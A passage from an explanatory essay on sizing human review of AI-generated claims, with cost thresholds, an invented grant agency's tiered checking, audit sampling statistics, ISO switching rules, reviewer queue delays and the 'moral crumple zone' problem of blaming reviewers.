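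Suppose that 5% of claims are false, the reviewer catches 60% of them and rejects 3% of true ones, a check costs £40, and a wrong rejection costs £200. The right-hand side is £40 for the check plus an expected £5.70 for wrong rejections, or £45.70. The reviewer catches a false claim in 3% of checks (5% × 60%), so the threshold is £45.70 divided by 0.03, or about £1,520. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

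| Assumption | Loss above which the check pays |
|---|---|
| Original example | £1,520 |
| A wrong rejection costs £2,000 | £3,230 |
| The reviewer catches only 20% of false claims | £4,570 |
| Only 1% of claims are false | £7,660 |
| Second reviewer, independent errors | £3,600 |
| Second reviewer, shared blind spots | £10,800 |

The second row is an argument for holds, because a check has to prevent much more harm to be worthwhile if the office permanently loses the true claims a reviewer rejects. The last two rows use the earlier example of a second reviewer, who catches 60% of what the first one missed, or only 20% if they share blind spots. In the 20% case, the possible loss must be three times as large to justify the second review.

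The answer also depends on whose losses count. Alan Muney, who helped create PXDX, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. The new system made denials almost free to process. The patient bore the loss from a wrong denial, so an insurer that counted only its own losses would have had no reason to check for one. Appeals and laws such as Arizona's can shift part of that loss to the insurer.

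When a loss is hard to price, such as six months in jail, an office can set a maximum error rate instead. Lonkar proposes such limits for critical items like amounts and minus signs, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding them.

### One agency's week

The worked example is an invented agency that pays grants to small businesses. Software reads the applications and produces 1,000 claims a week, such as how many people a firm employs. The agency sorts the claims by how much it would lose if each were false. Reviewers cost £50 an hour.

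| Tier | Claims | Loss from a false claim | Checking | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 800 | £300 | Mechanical checks on all; a person spends 6 minutes on each of a random 5% | 4 |
| Standard | 150 | £1,000 | One reviewer, 12 minutes | 30 |
| Strict | 50 | £5,000 | Two separate reviewers, 30 minutes each | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 84 |

Reviewing every claim for 12 minutes would take 200 hours. The graded regime takes 84 hours, 50 of which go to 5% of the claims.

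The tiers follow from the cost rule. A 12-minute review costs £10, so with the earlier error rates it is worthwhile for losses above about £520, which includes those in the standard tier. If the mechanical checks in the light tier stop half the false claims and no true ones, about 2.6% of the remaining claims are false, and a review would be worthwhile only for losses above about £1,030. A second, independent 30-minute review is worthwhile for losses above about £2,400, so only the strict tier gets one.

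The next table compares the two regimes, assuming that 5% of claims in every tier are false and that each reviewer catches 60% of the false claims and wrongly holds 3% of the true ones. The longer reviews in the strict tier would probably catch more.

| | Graded regime | One review of every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time | 84 hours | 200 hours |
| False claims that pass | 22.8 | 20 |
| True claims held | 8 | 28.5 |
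| Loss from false claims | £10,800 | £12,800 |

The graded regime lets more false claims through but loses less money on them, because most of the extra ones are low-value. If the agency kept the uniform reviews and added the same mechanical checks to the 800 low-value claims, its loss would fall to £10,400. That is £400 less than under the graded regime, but staff time would cost £5,800 more.

The result also depends on whether the two reviewers in the strict tier tend to miss the same errors. If they do, and the second catches only a fifth of what the first missed, the loss rises to about £12,800 and the advantage over uniform review disappears. The agency should therefore give them different evidence. One could read the application and the other look up the firm's tax records, without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

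The graded regime would produce about 35 holds a week and the uniform one 58. At 20 minutes each, settling them would add about 12 hours of work a week under the graded regime and 20 under the uniform one.

Each claim also needs a label that stays with it in the payment system, such as "mechanical checks only" or "held, waiting for tax records". An official who wants to use a light-tier claim for a larger decision can then see that nobody has read it. The claim should move to a stricter tier first, because it was put in the light tier on the basis that an error would cause only a small loss, and an error in the larger decision could cause a bigger one.

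### What a clean sample proves

The 5% sample is the agency's only regular check on the light tier. Suppose its auditors review 300 claims chosen at random and find no errors. If 1% of claims were false, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any large sample without errors, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of claims reviewed.

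At 40 claims a week, the agency needs about eight weeks to reach 300 claims. With the error rate assumed in the example, perfect auditors would find about eight false claims by then, and the manager would learn that the mechanical checks were missing quite a lot of errors.

Auditors miss false claims too. If they catch only 60% of them, 300 clean results put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.7%, and it would take about 500 to bring that limit back to 1%. For errors as hard to spot as the accounting mistakes in Beck's experiment, where the catch rate was 31%, the limit after 300 would be 3.2%. The agency has to know its auditors' catch rate to interpret the sample, and seeding errors is one way to measure it. Seeding five a week would give 100 in 20 weeks.

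The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent. Lonkar points out that invoices from one supplier, or pages from one document, may not be. If the 300 claims came from 30 applications, and the software tended to get an application entirely right or entirely wrong, the sample would amount to only about 30 independent observations, and the limit would be 9.5%.

### When to tighten and when to relax

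Factories have long adjusted their checking to recent results. An inspector takes a sample from each *lot*, or batch of goods, and accepts the lot if the sample contains few enough faults. The international standard ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), sets out when to tighten or relax inspection. These switching rules protect the buyer if quality falls and reward a consistently good producer with less inspection.

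FAO's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans*, written for food inspectors, quotes two switching rules from the 1999 edition of ISO 2859-1. Inspectors must tighten inspection as soon as two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, and they return to normal inspection after five lots in a row pass. A chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* adds that inspectors may relax inspection when a running score reaches 30. They return to normal after one failed lot, and they stop accepting goods under these rules after five lots fail under tightened inspection. In a simpler diagram in the FAO document, inspectors may relax inspection after ten lots without a rejection, and no score is used.

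The agency could treat each week's sample of 40 light-tier claims as a lot that fails if the auditors find two or more errors, and tighten its checks if two of five weeks fail. If the auditors would find errors in 1% of all light-tier claims, each week has a 6% chance of failing, and the agency has about a 3% chance of tightening needlessly within five weeks. If that rate jumps to 5%, each week has a 60% chance of failing, and the agency has a 91% chance of tightening within five weeks.

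Those chances again depend on how many false claims the auditors catch. If 5% of claims are false but the auditors catch only 60% of the false ones, they find errors in 3% of all claims. The chance of tightening within five weeks then drops from 91% to 55%.

In the standard, tightened inspection means allowing fewer faults. The agency could also enlarge its sample from 5% to 20%, which would take 12 more hours a week. If five weeks fail under tightened inspection, the light tier should close until somebody finds the cause. Sending all 800 claims to a reviewer would take 160 hours, more than the agency can spare, so most would have to wait.

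Closing one part of the tier is much easier. ISO requires inspectors to apply the rules separately to each producer and production process, and the agency can do the same for each kind of claim. If the errors are all in 100 claims about staff numbers, reviewing those takes 20 hours. But a sample split among several kinds of claim takes longer to reveal a problem in any one of them.

A new version of the software should count as a new process, since Transpara's scores changed between versions. The agency would then go back to normal checking, whatever level of checking the old version had reached. The 2026 edition of the standard also lets inspectors skip randomly chosen lots from qualified producers. An agency should be cautious about copying this, because software can change without notice and a skipped week provides no evidence.

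### The objection from delay

Every gate slows the chain, and the delay can grow sharply as reviewers near full capacity. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a queue to model a team that reviews AI drafts. The average wait is proportional to *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the team's time already in use. Suppose the agency has 120 hours of reviewing time a week, and reviews and holds take 96 of them. Then *u* is 80% and the factor is 4. If the number of claims rises by 19%, *u* reaches 95%, the factor becomes 19, and claims wait nearly five times as long.

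Bartolucci and Vivo also show that it is rational for busy reviewers to check fewer drafts and spend less time on each, because every minute on one draft delays all the others. If reviewers are left to handle a surge on their own, each will skim, and scrutiny will fall unnoticed. The agency can prevent this by fixing the minutes for each tier and having a manager decide how to respond to a surge. The manager might use the cost rule to decide whether to move one kind of claim to a lighter tier for a month, and record the decision.

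Removing the gate does not always save time, because someone has to repair the errors that get through. If 5% of claims are false and the reviewer catches 60% of them, a 12-minute review prevents 0.03 errors on average. Leaving aside the time spent on holds, the review saves work if repairing one error takes more than 6 hours and 40 minutes. Correcting a misspelt name takes far less, while recovering a grant from a firm that has already spent it may take much more.

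Delay does the most damage when a hold stops something people urgently need. The agency can pay the undisputed part of a grant and hold the rest. American bomber crews took a similarly reversible step when they started their engines. Each hold should also have a deadline and a named person who must decide by then, so that it doesn't become a rejection for which nobody is responsible.

### Reviewers who are worse than the machine

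People working with AI often do worse than the AI alone, but a reviewer who can only hold claims can make more mistakes and still help. By the formula for residual error, her review lowers the share of false claims among those that pass whenever she holds a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones.

Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, and a reviewer holds 30% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. She judges 93.7% of claims correctly, compared with the machine's 98%, but the error rate among the claims she passes still falls to about 1.5%. In 1,000 claims, she stops 6 false ones and 49 true ones. If each review costs £10 and each needless hold costs £200, her review is worth the cost only when a false claim would cause a loss of more than £3,300. The benefit also disappears if the person who settles the holds overrules correct claims too readily.

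If a reviewer holds back true claims as often as false ones, the agency should retrain her, give her better evidence or remove the gate. Using a better machine may cost less than adding a check. In *Counting the Bandages*, having a smaller model write the drafts and a stronger one review them cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model do the work alone.

An agency may still want people who can work without the machine, in case it breaks down or makes an error that every checking tool shares. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with planted errors while their checking software is switched off. In its invented example, an organisation detects 91.1% of errors with the software and 50.0% without it, at the same false alarm rate, but everyday results would show only the first figure.

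### Blame without power

Naming a reviewer also creates somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses that term for the human operators nearest to an automated system, who take the blame when it fails although they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

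In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They reacted wrongly, and all 228 people on board died. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over, so by that definition only the crew could have failed.

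Blame does not always fall this way. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public slowly, after investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability, and a few well-known accidents cannot show how common the pattern is.

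The term also does not excuse every reviewer. Judged by the four conditions for effective oversight, Larry Mason at Goldberg Segalla was much better placed to catch a fake citation than the officials who read Deloitte's draft.

Workload records help tell these situations apart. One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to the company's scorecard. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours every working day would have had about ten seconds per claim. The doctor signed the denials, but nobody could have read that many files, so whoever designed the queue shares the responsibility.

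The agency can record how long each review took, how many claims the reviewer had that day and what evidence was available. The manager who sets the week's hours should also sign that record. If a reviewer passes a false claim after two minutes in the 30-minute tier, an investigator can find out whether the reviewer was careless or had 40 more claims to finish that day.
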